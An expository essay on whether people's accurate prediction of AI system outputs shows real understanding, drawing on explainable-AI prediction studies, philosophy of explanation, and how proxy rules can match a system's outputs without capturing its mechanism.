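# Whether accurate prediction of AI outputs shows accurate understanding of the system

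## Prediction tests and what is inferred from them

In an output prediction test, a person predicts what an AI system will output for given inputs, and a researcher scores the predictions against the actual outputs. Researchers in human-computer interaction and explainable AI (the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people) use these tests to find out whether people understand a system. A high score shows that the person could predict the system's outputs for the inputs in the test, but whether it shows more than that is disputed.

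Suppose someone studies a social media feed for a few minutes without being told how a system ordered the posts. She then sees 20 pairs of new posts and predicts which post in each pair the system would rank higher. She gets 16 right. What does her score show about her understanding of the system?

Her score of 16 out of 20 shows that she was probably not guessing, since a person flipping a coin for every pair would get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time. But 20 pairs is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for her long-run accuracy runs from roughly 56% to 94%, so she may be nearly perfect or only a little better than chance. She has very likely learned something about the system, but it is hard to say what.

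The case resembles a real experiment. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 people a feed of political posts sorted by one of 25 ranking algorithms. Participants spent at least a minute with the feed, then answered ten practice questions with feedback and thirty test questions without it. Each question paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. The figure of 16 out of 20 comes from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They gave 200 people 20 test trials each and counted 80% correct as accurate prediction when they compared what people predicted with what they could explain.

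### Mental models

Researchers would call whatever the person in the example learned about the feed her mental model of the system, meaning an internal picture she uses to anticipate what the system will do. A mental model can be very simple. Popowski and colleagues point out that nobody needs to know the thermodynamics of refrigeration to work the controls of a fridge, but they do require that the model let its owner work through what-ifs, such as what will happen if she turns a dial.

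In their example of a snack vending machine, one customer thinks that you pay, choose an item and find it in the opening. Another thinks that the button sends a signal, a metal spiral turns, and the bag moves forward and falls. The first customer has a functional model, which covers which inputs lead to which outputs but not how the machine produces them. The second has a mechanistic model, which describes the internal process that produces the outputs. For the feed, a functional model might be "angry posts end up on top", and a mechanistic one might be "a neural network gives each post a toxicity score and the system sorts by the score". Both customers will predict the machine equally well on an ordinary day, but only the second will have any idea what to do when a bag gets stuck.

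Most prediction studies aim to measure functional understanding, some of them explicitly. Popowski and colleagues were mainly concerned with people's grasp of inputs and outputs, whatever the true internal behaviour. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) separates functional from "structural" (mechanistic) understanding, then defines objective understanding as functional understanding because it is generally easier to measure. That is sensible in an experiment, but a reader who skips the definitions can mistake a result about prediction for a result about mechanism.

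The concept of a mental model is less settled than its wide use suggests. The workshop outline *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) lists as open questions which assumptions underlie the various methods of eliciting a person's mental model, and how to capture a model that keeps changing while the person uses the system.

A full mechanistic model is especially hard to obtain for language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes how the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until it picks a marker that ends the text. The model computes the probabilities using numerical weights acquired in training. A large model can have hundreds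 of billions of these weights, and they contain no readable rule that a user could look up to check her guess.

People can still predict such systems. Popowski and colleagues note that if a developer asks a language model to sort posts into political and non-political, a reader can probably predict most of its answers, even though the model's architecture is quite different from her brain. She uses her own idea of what counts as political, and her answers mostly agree with the model's.

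### Where the tests come from

In this debate, "simulatability" first referred to a property of systems. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for calling machine-learning models interpretable without saying what they meant, and set out several possible meanings. One was simulatability, which meant that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. A decision tree with three questions is simulatable in this sense, but one with thousands of branches is not. Lipton concluded that being a decision tree or a linear model is not enough to make a model interpretable. This sense is still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts a model as simulatable if a human can inspect all of it at once and calculate its output, and limits the depth of its decision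 trees for that reason.

A year after Lipton's paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) turned the idea into experiments on people in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They made a similar complaint, that researchers judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed scored tasks. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and must predict the system's output, such as which of two new posts it will rank higher. Later studies also run this task without an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts how the output would change if the input changed in a stated way, such as whether the top-ranked post would still rank first with half as many likes. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally framed this task in reverse, asking what would have to change in the input to produce a desired output, but they allowed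 for variants.

The version with a stated change is now common in work on language models. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A person who believes the explanation will expect the model to answer "yes" about penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has given her a wrong mental model of the system, even though "no" is the correct answer.

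In every prediction test, participants must predict what the system outputs, whether or not it is right. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told participants that they were dealing with a "robot", showed them its answer to a yes/no question and asked them to guess its answer to a changed version, without giving their own opinion. The instruction matters because, when a system is usually right, someone who knows the subject can score well by answering the question herself, while knowing nothing in particular about the system. An instruction cannot entirely prevent this. Baer and colleagues went further and built artificial data, wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into class A or class B, so that participants had no knowledge of the subject to fall back on.

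The meaning of simulatability shifted with these experiments. Chen and colleagues use it for how well humans can predict a model's outputs from its explanations, and the term is now used more broadly for how well people, or language models standing in for them, can predict a system. In Lipton's sense, a person simulates a small decision tree by carrying out the tree's own steps, so succeeding means knowing the mechanism. A prediction test scores only whether the predictions match the outputs, regardless of how the person made them.

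Many studies use the tests to grade explanations rather than people. The usual method is to have the same predictor try twice. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes it as follows, with x for the original input, y for the system's answer to it, x′ for the changed input, e for the explanation and P for the predictor:

first prediction = P(x, y, x′)

second prediction = P(x, y, e, x′)

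Only e differs between the two lines, so any gain in accuracy is due to the explanation. Hong and Roth subtract the first accuracy from the second. If people predict 60% of the answers without the explanation and 75% with it, the explanation is credited with 15 percentage points. The other 60% reflects luck, general knowledge and whatever people could gather from the system's first answer. Subtraction therefore avoids crediting an explanation with what people could do without it, but it doesn't show how people used the explanation to get the extra 15 points.

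### Why researchers do not simply ask

Asking people whether they understand the system, instead of testing their predictions, is a poor way to measure their understanding. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five explanation methods and found that users' ratings of explanation quality did not predict how much the explanations helped in simulation tests. Baer and colleagues found that self-ratings, averaged over their four groups, correlated with prediction accuracy at 0.24 or less. In the group that received the least accurate explanations, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That group's average accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

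The researcher gets the right answer to every item in a prediction test by running the system, so nobody has to judge whether a participant's account of the system is good enough. Prediction tests are also cheap. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended simplified tasks partly because lay people can do them, so a study can recruit more participants for less money than one with doctors or judges. Baer and colleagues paid each participant £3 for about 20 minutes, or £600 in total. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) used only eight inputs, of which a classifier had labelled four forged and four authentic, and describes the task as "a quick window" into how well participants understood the AI.

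A person can have a good sense of a pattern but be unable to describe it, especially when the pattern is a bump in an abstract curve. A test that requires only an answer of "A" or "B" does not penalise this inability.

Researchers want to measure users' mental models because they expect other outcomes to depend on them. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) sets out a scheme in which a good mental model enables users to trust a system appropriately and perform well with it. The score on a prediction test is therefore worth having if it accurately reflects the user's mental model.

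### The inference

*Micro-entries* (2020) states the usual reasoning in a sentence: if users can correctly and consistently predict a system's outputs, it follows that their mental model should be more complete. A few lines further on comes a caveat, that simple prediction tasks may not capture whether users understand why the predicted result will happen. Spelled out in full, and applied to the person with 16 right answers, the reasoning goes like this:

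1. The person predicts new outputs well above chance.
2. Something in her head produces those predictions.
3. The best explanation of her success is that her mental model matches the system.
4. So she understands the system.

The first premise can be checked by counting. The items must be new because a person could get old ones right from memory. The second premise is hard to deny once luck is ruled out, but it is a very modest claim, because the "something" could be a detailed theory of the ranking algorithm or a habit of picking the angrier post.

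The problems begin with premise 3, which is an inference to the best explanation. Such an inference accepts a hypothesis because it would account for the evidence better than its rivals do, so it is weak when a rival accounts for the evidence equally well. Suppose the system sorts posts by likes, but a person thinks it sorts them by replies. If the posts with the most likes in the test also have the most replies, she will get the same score as someone who knows the true rule. Baer and colleagues rely on a cautious form of premise 3, that above-chance prediction in a task without domain knowledge "should require some grasp of the decision rule". They designed their study to rule out one rival explanation, but they concede that a participant might predict well without fully grasping the rule. Some of their participants predicted accurately and then described the wrong pattern.

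The step from 3 to 4 is also disputed, and would be even if premise 3 were established. A mental model can match a system's outputs or its workings, and a prediction test directly tests only the match in outputs. Whether that match amounts to understanding depends on which account of understanding one accepts. Baer and colleagues treat prediction as one of several abilities that count as evidence of understanding, none of which fully captures it.

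The disputed inference is easily confused with its converse, which is the title of a paper by Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. One can accept that understanding a system requires being able to predict it and still reject step 4, because prediction may be necessary for understanding without being sufficient. On this view a low score is strong evidence against understanding, but a high score does not establish it. Even the converse has exceptions. A random number generator is simple to explain, but no explanation of it will help anyone guess the next number. The same holds to a lesser degree for a language model that picks its tokens at random, because it may give different answers to the same question.

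The disputed steps raise three questions. The first is whether people can predict well by using a proxy rule, which the system does not follow but which often matches its outputs, as with replies and likes. The second is whether people with wrong beliefs about the mechanism can predict well and keep doing so. The third is whether researchers should add other tests, such as asking people to state the rule they think the system follows, or giving them different kinds of inputs from those they learned on. Asking for the rule in words has a drawback, because it brings back the verbal difficulty that prediction tests avoid.

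## What understanding a system could mean

Researchers broadly agree that explanations should produce understanding but, according to *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), they know little about what forms understanding takes or how to measure it. Four accounts cover most of the positions in this debate. One way to compare them is to ask what each implies about a perfect predictor, a person who would correctly predict every output in a test, however long the test.

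### Anticipating what the system will do

On the functional account, a person understands a system if she can anticipate its behaviour well enough for her purposes. The account owes much to the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who wrote in 1983 that people's internal models of the things they use provide "predictive and explanatory power for understanding the interaction" (quoted on the reference page *Mental Models*). For Norman, a model can be wrong about the inside of a device as long as it works for the person using it. But he mentioned explanatory power alongside predictive power, so anyone who thinks prediction is enough goes further than he did.

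A functional model of one system may be of little use for understanding others. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) gives the example of a light switch. A person who knows only that flipping the switch lights the bulb can work the switch, but someone who knows how the circuit works can also make sense of many other electrical devices.

On the functional account, someone who can perfectly predict a system's outputs understands the system, provided that predictions are what she needs. A user who wants her posts near the top of a feed may need nothing more. An auditor checking whether the system penalises posts written in dialect needs to know what the ranking depends on, and she could predict hundreds of pairs correctly without finding out. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that functional understanding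 falls short of many of the goals of explainable AI.

Functional understanding also comes in degrees. According to *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, the precision of a person's predictions and the range of circumstances they cover roughly measure how much she understands, other things being equal. Because other things are not always equal, the paper treats prediction as only one criterion. For scientific understanding, it also requires that people can communicate what they understand.

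### Prediction as one ability among several

The abilities account also looks at what a person can do, but it counts more than prediction. Baer and colleagues take this line when they treat prediction as one piece of evidence among several. For an AI system the relevant abilities fall into roughly six groups, which the feed can illustrate:

- recognising what an output means, such as that a post's position shows its rank
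- assessing whether an output is reasonable
- predicting outputs
- intervening, for example by rewriting a post so that it rises
- explaining why a post rose
- designing a system that would rank posts in the same way

The later abilities tend to be harder, but a person can have one of them without having all the earlier ones. The abilities also draw on different knowledge. A person can learn to predict just by watching inputs and outputs. To intervene, she has to work back from the output she wants to the change that would produce it, so she usually needs to know which features of the input affect the output.

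Someone who can predict a system's outputs perfectly has some understanding of it, and she would have more if she could also intervene on the system and explain its behavior. None of these abilities alone is enough for full understanding.

Critics object that people can display an ability without understanding anything, as when someone recites a memorized explanation or guesses correctly on a system that has only two possible outputs. Defenders reply that this doesn't count as explaining or predicting, and that a careful researcher can detect it by asking for the explanation in other words or by adding more varied items. The opposite objection is that a person may understand a system but be unable to show it, as when she cannot put what she knows into words. Defenders can concede this, since they want a concept that researchers can measure rather than a definition that covers every conceivable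 case.

In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart says that understanding requires skills instead of abilities. A skill in this sense is specific to a task, can be learned, and is partly under the person's control. The person must also be responsible for having it. This seems to exclude a person whose correct predictions come from a device somebody gave her.

### Whether explanation and prediction have the same form

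The functional and abilities accounts both give a perfect predictor some credit for her predictions. A much older argument in the philosophy of science would give her more. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is an argument of the following form:

1. One or more laws of nature (metals expand when heated).
2. The particular conditions (this rail is metal, and the sun heated it).
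3. Therefore, the event (the rail expanded).

The argument explains why the rail expanded if we already know that it did, and it predicts the expansion if we work through it in the morning, before the sun reaches the rail. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in what we know at the time. According to this symmetry thesis, every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

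Hempel held that an explanation lets us understand why an event happened in the sense that it shows the event "was to be expected" (quoted in Chirimuuta, 2020, *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*). If he was right, a person who derives a system's outputs from correct laws about the system has everything she needs to understand those outputs.

The standard counterexamples target the claim that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. A falling barometer, for example, is a good basis for predicting a storm, but it does not explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Hempel's supporters can answer that the link between barometers and storms is not a law, since anyone can break it by tampering with the barometer.

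That answer does not work for the flagpole. Suppose the sun stands 45 degrees above the horizon and a flagpole casts a shadow 10 metres long on level ground. Light travels in straight lines, so

height = length of shadow × tan(angle of the sun)

and because tan 45° = 1, the pole must be 10 metres high. The law is genuine, the premises are true and the deduction is valid, yet the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres high. Somebody built it that high. Used in the other direction, the same equation does give an explanation: the height of the pole and the angle of the sun explain the length of the shadow. The logical form is the same in both directions, so form alone cannot be what makes an argument explanatory.

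By 1965 Hempel treated this half of the thesis as an open question, but he still defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have been a prediction. That claim has a counterexample too. Paresis, a late form of syphilis that damages the brain, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and most of them never get it. A patient's syphilis seems to explain his paresis, but no doctor could have predicted the paresis from it. A supporter of Hempel can reply that syphilis is only part of the explanation, and that the full explanation, if anybody knew it, would have allowed the prediction.

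The barometer case is the closest of these to a prediction test. In a feed that sorts by likes, a striking post will attract both likes and replies. A person who watches the replies can therefore predict the ranking, as a sailor with a barometer can predict a storm, without learning why one post ranks above another.

### Grasping a true explanation

If a good prediction need not explain anything, one option is to define understanding by explanation instead. In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Strevens (2013) holds that a person understands why something happens if and only if she grasps a correct scientific explanation of it. In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa also focuses on the understanding that good explanations provide, which he calls either "explanatory understanding" or "understanding-why".

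Grasping an explanation requires more than knowledge. Strevens imagines someone who knows Newton's laws and has heard from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but cannot see how. She knows every proposition in the explanation and knows that they fit together, but she does not understand why Kepler's laws hold. A participant in a study of AI systems who repeats the developer's description of a system without following it would be in the same position.

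The word "correct" excludes false explanations. Strevens's example is the young-earth creationist who believes that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. His story may be detailed and coherent, and he may feel strongly that he understands the canyon, but he does not understand how it formed. Strevens allows for a narrow sense of "understanding" in which it is enough to grasp an explanation that meets the internal standards for a good one, whether or not it is true, but he thinks people almost never use the word that way in everyday speech.

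On this account, a person understands why a system gave an output if she grasps the true explanation of it. Someone who predicts every output correctly by relying on a regularity that happens to hold does not understand why the system gave those outputs.

Strevens holds that a person can grasp an explanation without being able to state it. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about simulatability) described someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and comes to see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. She cannot put the reason into words and has to show people the orrery. Lipton concluded that she has understanding without an explanation. Strevens thinks she grasps an explanation but cannot articulate it.

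The explanatory account sets a high standard for AI systems. Páez argues that we cannot reach true explanations of particular decisions by opaque models such as deep neural networks, because knowing a network's training data, weights and structure does not let us trace a decision back to its causes. He takes this as a reason to stop tying understanding to true explanation. But one could accept his premise and conclude instead that nobody yet understands why these models decide as they do. The premise may also not hold forever, since a subfield called mechanistic interpretability tries to find the working principles inside trained networks.

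### Understanding through a false model

Scientists often use models they know to be false. The ideal gas model ignores the long-range forces between molecules, and some models in evolutionary biology assume infinitely large populations. Scientists still seem to learn something about real gases and populations from them. Catherine Elgin, a philosopher who calls such models "felicitous falsehoods", concludes that understanding does not always require truth, and that a model with false assumptions can be "true enough" for a purpose. Philosophers call this a non-factive account of understanding. An intermediate position, which Páez also describes, requires the central claims to be true but allows peripheral ones to be false.

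Strevens thinks the examples do not show this. On his reading, setting the long-range forces to zero in a gas model expresses the true claim that those forces make no difference to the approximate truth of Boyle's law (the rule that a gas's pressure rises as its volume shrinks). A scientist who knows how to read the model can learn this truth from it, even though the model is literally false.

A non-factive account still needs a way to separate useful falsehoods from mere instruments. Henk de Regt, who develops the account for science, relies on intelligibility. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms without exact calculation. Someone who understands how a gas behaves can tell that squeezing it will raise the pressure before working out by how much. Intelligibility depends partly on the skills and background of the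 theory's users, so a theory may be intelligible only to specialists.

On the non-factive account, therefore, someone can predict perfectly without understanding. De Regt and his colleague Dennis Dieks considered an oracle, a black box that predicts every observation correctly, and denied that it would count as a scientific theory, because its users would not grasp how it arrived at its predictions. The account also allows that someone with a false but intelligible model may understand quite well and still make mistakes.

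Chirimuuta argues that in parts of neuroscience researchers actually have to choose between the two. One of her cases is the motor cortex, a region of the brain involved in controlling movement. Researchers record from its neurons and try to work out which way a person intends to move, for instance in order to drive a robotic arm. A method in use for nearly three decades assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction, and adds the directions up:

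predicted movement = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + r₃d₃ + …

Here r is how fast a neuron fires and d is its preferred direction. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires three times as fast as one that prefers "left", and no others fire, the sum points about 18 degrees to the left of straight down. A researcher can see roughly where the arm will go without calculating anything. But the method assumes that firing rates vary with direction along a simple cosine curve and that the preferred directions are spread evenly, and both assumptions are false.

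Neural networks trained on the recordings do better. One let users reach targets faster than a later method that was still linear, meaning it also worked by weighting and adding. But the network's builders cannot give even a rough description of how it relates firing rates to movement. Chirimuuta finds the same pattern in models of vision, where simple models fail on natural images and trained networks succeed.

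She expects the trade-off to last. The neurons compute something very complicated, so a model that predicts them accurately must be too complicated for people to grasp. Even if someone recovered the network's function and wrote it out by hand, it would have so many terms that a scientist reading it would get little sense of how changing one would change the result. She expects the trade-off where a system has many nonlinear dependencies and researchers need predictions outside controlled conditions, but does not claim that it holds everywhere.

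The history of astronomy shows that accuracy and understanding can go together. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* notes that medieval astronomers predicted the planets well by adding circles upon circles, and that Newton's theory barely improved on their accuracy. But Newton needed only one law, which also covered falling apples and the tides. The same essay describes a recent experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, on tens of millions of simulated orbits. It predicted planets' positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to output the gravitational forces, its answers implied different laws for different parts of the data.

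Chirimuuta's argument about scientists and their models also applies to people who predict AI systems. People who understand a complicated system through a model simple enough to keep in their heads should get some predictions wrong, because the model leaves things out. A researcher who treats every wrong prediction as a lack of understanding will penalize them for the simplification that makes the system intelligible to them.

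### Five cases

The accounts are easier to tell apart when applied to particular people.

Suppose a system has ten yes/no inputs, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a person with an exceptional memory learns the output for every one. She can predict every output, and she can also say how the output would change if any input changed, by recalling a different line of the table. But she cannot say why the system gives any of these outputs, and a test of counterfactual simulation would not reveal this. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, takes understanding to consist in having a compact representation and being able to generate the information one needs from it. She has no such representation, because a table that stores every answer separately compresses nothing. With thirty yes/no inputs the table would have more than a billion lines, so for most real systems a person could memorise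 only a small part of it.

**The copied model.** Another person has a copy of the system on her laptop. She runs each test item through it and reports the output as her prediction. She will always be right if the copy makes any random choices in the same way as the original. The neuroscientists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli considered the equivalent for the brain, in a passage that Chirimuuta's 2018 draft discusses. They would hesitate to say that anyone understood how the brain produces behaviour if predicting that behaviour required running a detailed simulation of the circuit. Critics of prediction-based safety tests use a similar case.

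On the functional account, it is less clear whether she understands the system. She can anticipate what it will do, but Norman's mental models are internal to a person and hers is on a laptop. Sokol and Flach compare functional models to the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. They also distinguish a transparent system from an explained one, and hold that only explanation leads to understanding. So being able to simulate a system does not guarantee understanding it, even if the person does the simulating herself. Someone could carry out every step of a small decision tree with a pencil, and so simulate it in the original sense of "simulatability", without knowing why the steps come in that order or what the labels mean.

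Someone who thinks the feed sorts by replies, when it sorts by likes, has a proxy rule that nearly always works. On the functional account, that is enough for understanding as long as the rule keeps working. On the explanatory account, she is like the creationist at the Grand Canyon. Her case is harder for the non-factive account, because her model is false, useful and easy to reason with, which de Regt and Elgin say a good model can be. A non-factivist might object that an idealisation simplifies the factors that matter, whereas her rule picks out the wrong factor, but could equally say that the rule is true enough for reading the feed, though not for influencing it.

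Suppose an engineer helped build a language model. She knows its architecture and how her team trained it, and she can explain why that kind of training produces fluent text, but she can't predict the model's reply to a new question. Sokol and Flach recount the vision scientist David Marr's argument that nobody can understand how birds fly by studying only their feathers, because the feathers make sense only once one understands aerodynamics. Gao and Ganguli similarly argue that the builders of artificial networks know every connection, the learning rule and the complete training history, but still lack a meaningful understanding of how the networks work.

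So it matters what the engineer is supposed to understand. She can explain how the system came to write fluent text but not why it gave this particular reply. On the abilities account, she can intervene in ways that users can't, such as changing the training data. But it would be generous to say she can design the system in the full sense, since training, not the engineer, determined how the weights work together.

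A spectator watching a strong chess engine play a club player is confident that the engine will win, but she has no idea what it will play next. If she could reliably predict its moves, she could play as well as it does. She predicts the result by thinking of the engine as a player that wants to win and finds good moves, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. That description may be literally false of a program, but it lets her foresee a characteristic consequence without calculating, as de Regt requires. For Strevens, it matters why she expects the engine to win. She has an explanation if she grasps that the engine searches more positions than its opponent can and that the opponent will eventually make a mistake it can exploit, but not if she has only seen its record of past wins.

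The engineer and the spectator can't predict exact outputs, yet both understand something about their systems. They show that understanding can exist without the ability to predict individual outputs. They don't show that it can exist without any ability to predict, because each can still predict something, such as the result of a game.

| Person | Functional | Abilities | Explanatory | Non-factive |
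|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised table | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Copied model | Only if help from outside counts | Partly | No | No |
| Proxy rule | Yes, while it works | Partly | No | Disputed |
| Engineer | Not of single replies | Partly | Of the training, not of single replies | Of the training, not of single replies |
| Chess spectator | Of the result, not the moves | Partly | Only if she grasps why it wins | Of the result, not the moves |

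Under the abilities account, the answer in every row is "partly". This makes the account hard to refute, but also not very informative until a researcher says which abilities matter for their purpose.

### Which disagreements affect a test

Some of these disagreements are about words. A functionalist and Strevens can agree that the light-switch user can turn on the light but won't know what to do when the circuit fails. They disagree only on whether to call this "understanding". A researcher can avoid the dispute by writing "functional understanding" and defining it. The dispute between Elgin and Strevens over the ideal gas is also partly about words. Both think the model helps scientists understand gases, and neither wants them to stop using it.

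The proxy rule creates a disagreement that different wording won't settle, because each view of understanding requires different evidence. If understanding requires a true account of what the system does, a researcher has to find out which rule a participant is using, either with diagnostic items, on which the rival rules predict different outputs, or with an explanation test. If a false rule can be good enough, she has to establish which cases the rule works for, and doesn't need to know what the participant believes about the mechanism.

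Because participants could run a copied model, an experimenter has to decide what help to allow. If she wants to measure what they have grasped, she should take away the laptop. She could also borrow de Regt's criterion and ask which way an output would change before participants have time to work it out exactly. For example, she could ask whether a post would rise or fall if it had twice as many replies. Banning tools would not catch the person who memorised the table. To do that, she needs inputs that the table does not cover, and there may not be any if the system has only 1,024 possible inputs.

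The right level of detail for the questions depends on the kind of understanding being tested. The engineer and the spectator score low on a test of exact replies and high on a test of general outcomes. Someone deciding whether to bet on the chess engine needs to know only the outcome, while its opponent would like to know the next move.

Anyone who accepts the abilities account also has to add other kinds of tasks. For the feed, a researcher could give participants a low-ranked post, ask them to change one thing to make it rise, and then run the system to see whether it does. The person with the replies rule would add replies but leave the likes unchanged, so the post would stay where it was. Participants would not have to describe the rule, so the task would not penalise someone who, like the woman with the orrery, has grasped an explanation she cannot put into words.

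## How a wrong model can give right predictions

How well a person scores with a proxy rule, such as replies in a feed that sorts by likes, depends on the agreement rate, a. This is the probability, over the items in the test, that the proxy rule and the system give the same output. If she applies her rule without slips, then on a test with n items

expected number right = n × a

expected number that expose her error = n × (1 − a)

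### Agreement rates in a real feed

For each of their ranking systems, Popowski and colleagues calculated how often other rules would have put the same post on top, and they listed the rules that did so for at least 70% of pairs. The first three columns below give their figures. The last two show what each figure would mean for a test with 20 independent items, if 16 right answers count as accurate prediction.

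| System puts first | Person thinks it puts first | Agreement rate | Items out of 20 that expose the error | Chance of 16 or more right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Most replies, retweets or views | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Best written | Least toxic | 85% | 3 | 83% |
| Best written | Left-wing | 71% | 5.8 | 27% |
| Highest ratio of likes, retweets and views | Most retweets | 82% | 3.6 | 72% |
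| Highest ratio of likes, retweets and views | Right-wing | 79% | 4.2 | 59% |
| Highest ratio of likes, retweets and views | Most replies | 76% | 4.8 | 46% |
| Presented as fact | Least toxic | 77% | 4.6 | 50% |
| About achievement | Least toxic | 76% | 4.8 | 46% |
| Newest | Right-wing | 72% | 5.6 | 30% |
| Newest | Most views | 71% | 5.8 | 27% |
| Newest | Most likes | 70% | 6 | 24% |

Take the system that ranks posts by writing quality, and a person who thinks it ranks the least toxic posts highest. She reaches 16 if she makes four mistakes or fewer. The binomial distribution gives the chances of zero, one, two, three and four mistakes:

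0.039 + 0.137 + 0.229 + 0.243 + 0.182 = 0.83

So she passes about five times in six with the wrong rule.

A longer test does not help if the pass mark stays at 80%. With more items, her score settles near 85%, which is above the mark, so her chance of passing rises. It is about 85% with 30 items and 93% with 100.

Raising the pass mark helps, but people who know the right rule also make mistakes. Suppose someone knows that the system ranks by writing quality but gets one pair in twenty wrong. She has a 19% chance of scoring exactly 18 out of 20, while the person with the toxicity rule has a 23% chance, so a score of 18 slightly favors the wrong rule. A perfect score is more informative, because the person who knows the right rule gets it 36% of the time and the other person only 4%.

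Practice with feedback can also fail to reveal the error. If people answer ten practice questions before the test, as in that study, about 20% of those with the toxicity rule will see no question that contradicts it. Others will see one or two, and may attribute them to their own carelessness or to noise in the system.

An agreement rate depends on the test items as well as the two rules being compared. Popowski and colleagues point out that their measure changes if the two rules swap roles, because they drew each pair from the extremes of whichever ranking the system used. A rule based on likes agrees with a system that sorts by date on 70% of pairs. Sorting by date is not among the matches for a system that sorts by likes, so agreement there was presumably lower.

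### When the two never disagree

If a = 1, the rules can't be told apart, however many items there are. In the feed that sorted by likes, the 100% agreement with replies came from the pairs the researchers sampled. A post can have many likes and few replies, and one such post would be enough to distinguish the rules.

In harder cases, two systems behave identically over a whole class of experiments. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two small networks that give the same outputs with the same probabilities for every input. Signals loop back between the units in one network and travel along a one-way chain in the other. The paper considers statistical tests that use only inputs and outputs at the networks' normal response time. It proves that any such test that wrongly reports a loop at most 5% of the time will also detect the real loop at most 5%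 of the time, however many trials are run. But recording from one unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer after about 17 trials.

The same thing happens, less neatly, in trained networks. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of internal units that carried the answer. By their main threshold, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Someone who correctly worked out one of these networks and applied that explanation to the rest would predict their outputs on that task perfectly, but would be wrong about the internal workings of many of them.

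Examining a system's internals does not always leave a single explanation either. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for some behaviour. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), several different circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour without error, each can have more than one valid interpretation, and the number of candidates grows steeply with model size. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises the same problem for explanations that specify both an algorithm and where in the network it runs. So internal evidence can rule out some explanations that prediction tests cannot, but it can still leave more than one.

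### Where the agreement comes from

A proxy rule can agree with a system because features of the inputs are correlated, because the test covers a narrow range of inputs, or because a wrong account of the mechanism predicts the same outputs as the correct one in ordinary use. These causes often occur together, but each stops producing agreement under different conditions.

The simplest reason a wrong model can give right predictions is that features are correlated. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) uses the extreme case in a proof. Suppose each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, which always have the same value. The system outputs "yes" when x₂ is zero or more, but someone explains it by saying that it outputs "yes" when x₁ is zero or more. This explanation predicts every output correctly even though it names the wrong feature. If users would accept a decision based on x₁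 but object to one based on x₂, they would not learn from the explanation that the system uses x₂.

Real features rarely match so perfectly, and then the range of the test matters. Suppose that likes and replies follow bell curves on a suitable scale, with a correlation of 0.8. If a researcher draws pairs of posts at random, the two rankings agree on

a = 1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π ≈ 0.80

of the pairs. If she takes one post from the eighth with the most likes and the other from the eighth with the fewest, they agree on more than 99%. A random test of 20 pairs would contain about four that expose the replies rule. The test with extreme pairs would usually contain none, although the system, the rule and the correlation are all the same. Popowski and colleagues used extreme pairs of this kind so that the posts in each question contrasted clearly under the system's ranking. That makes the questions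 fair, but it also makes them lenient towards proxy rules.

Tests on a narrow range of inputs can hide errors even in a proxy that researchers derive from the system itself. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close nested brackets. They then simplified a network's internal representations, as researchers often do to make a network readable. With one method, they could cut part of the representation to as few as four dimensions, and the simplified network still gave the same answer as the original almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original remained nearly perfect, but the simplified network matched it considerably less often.

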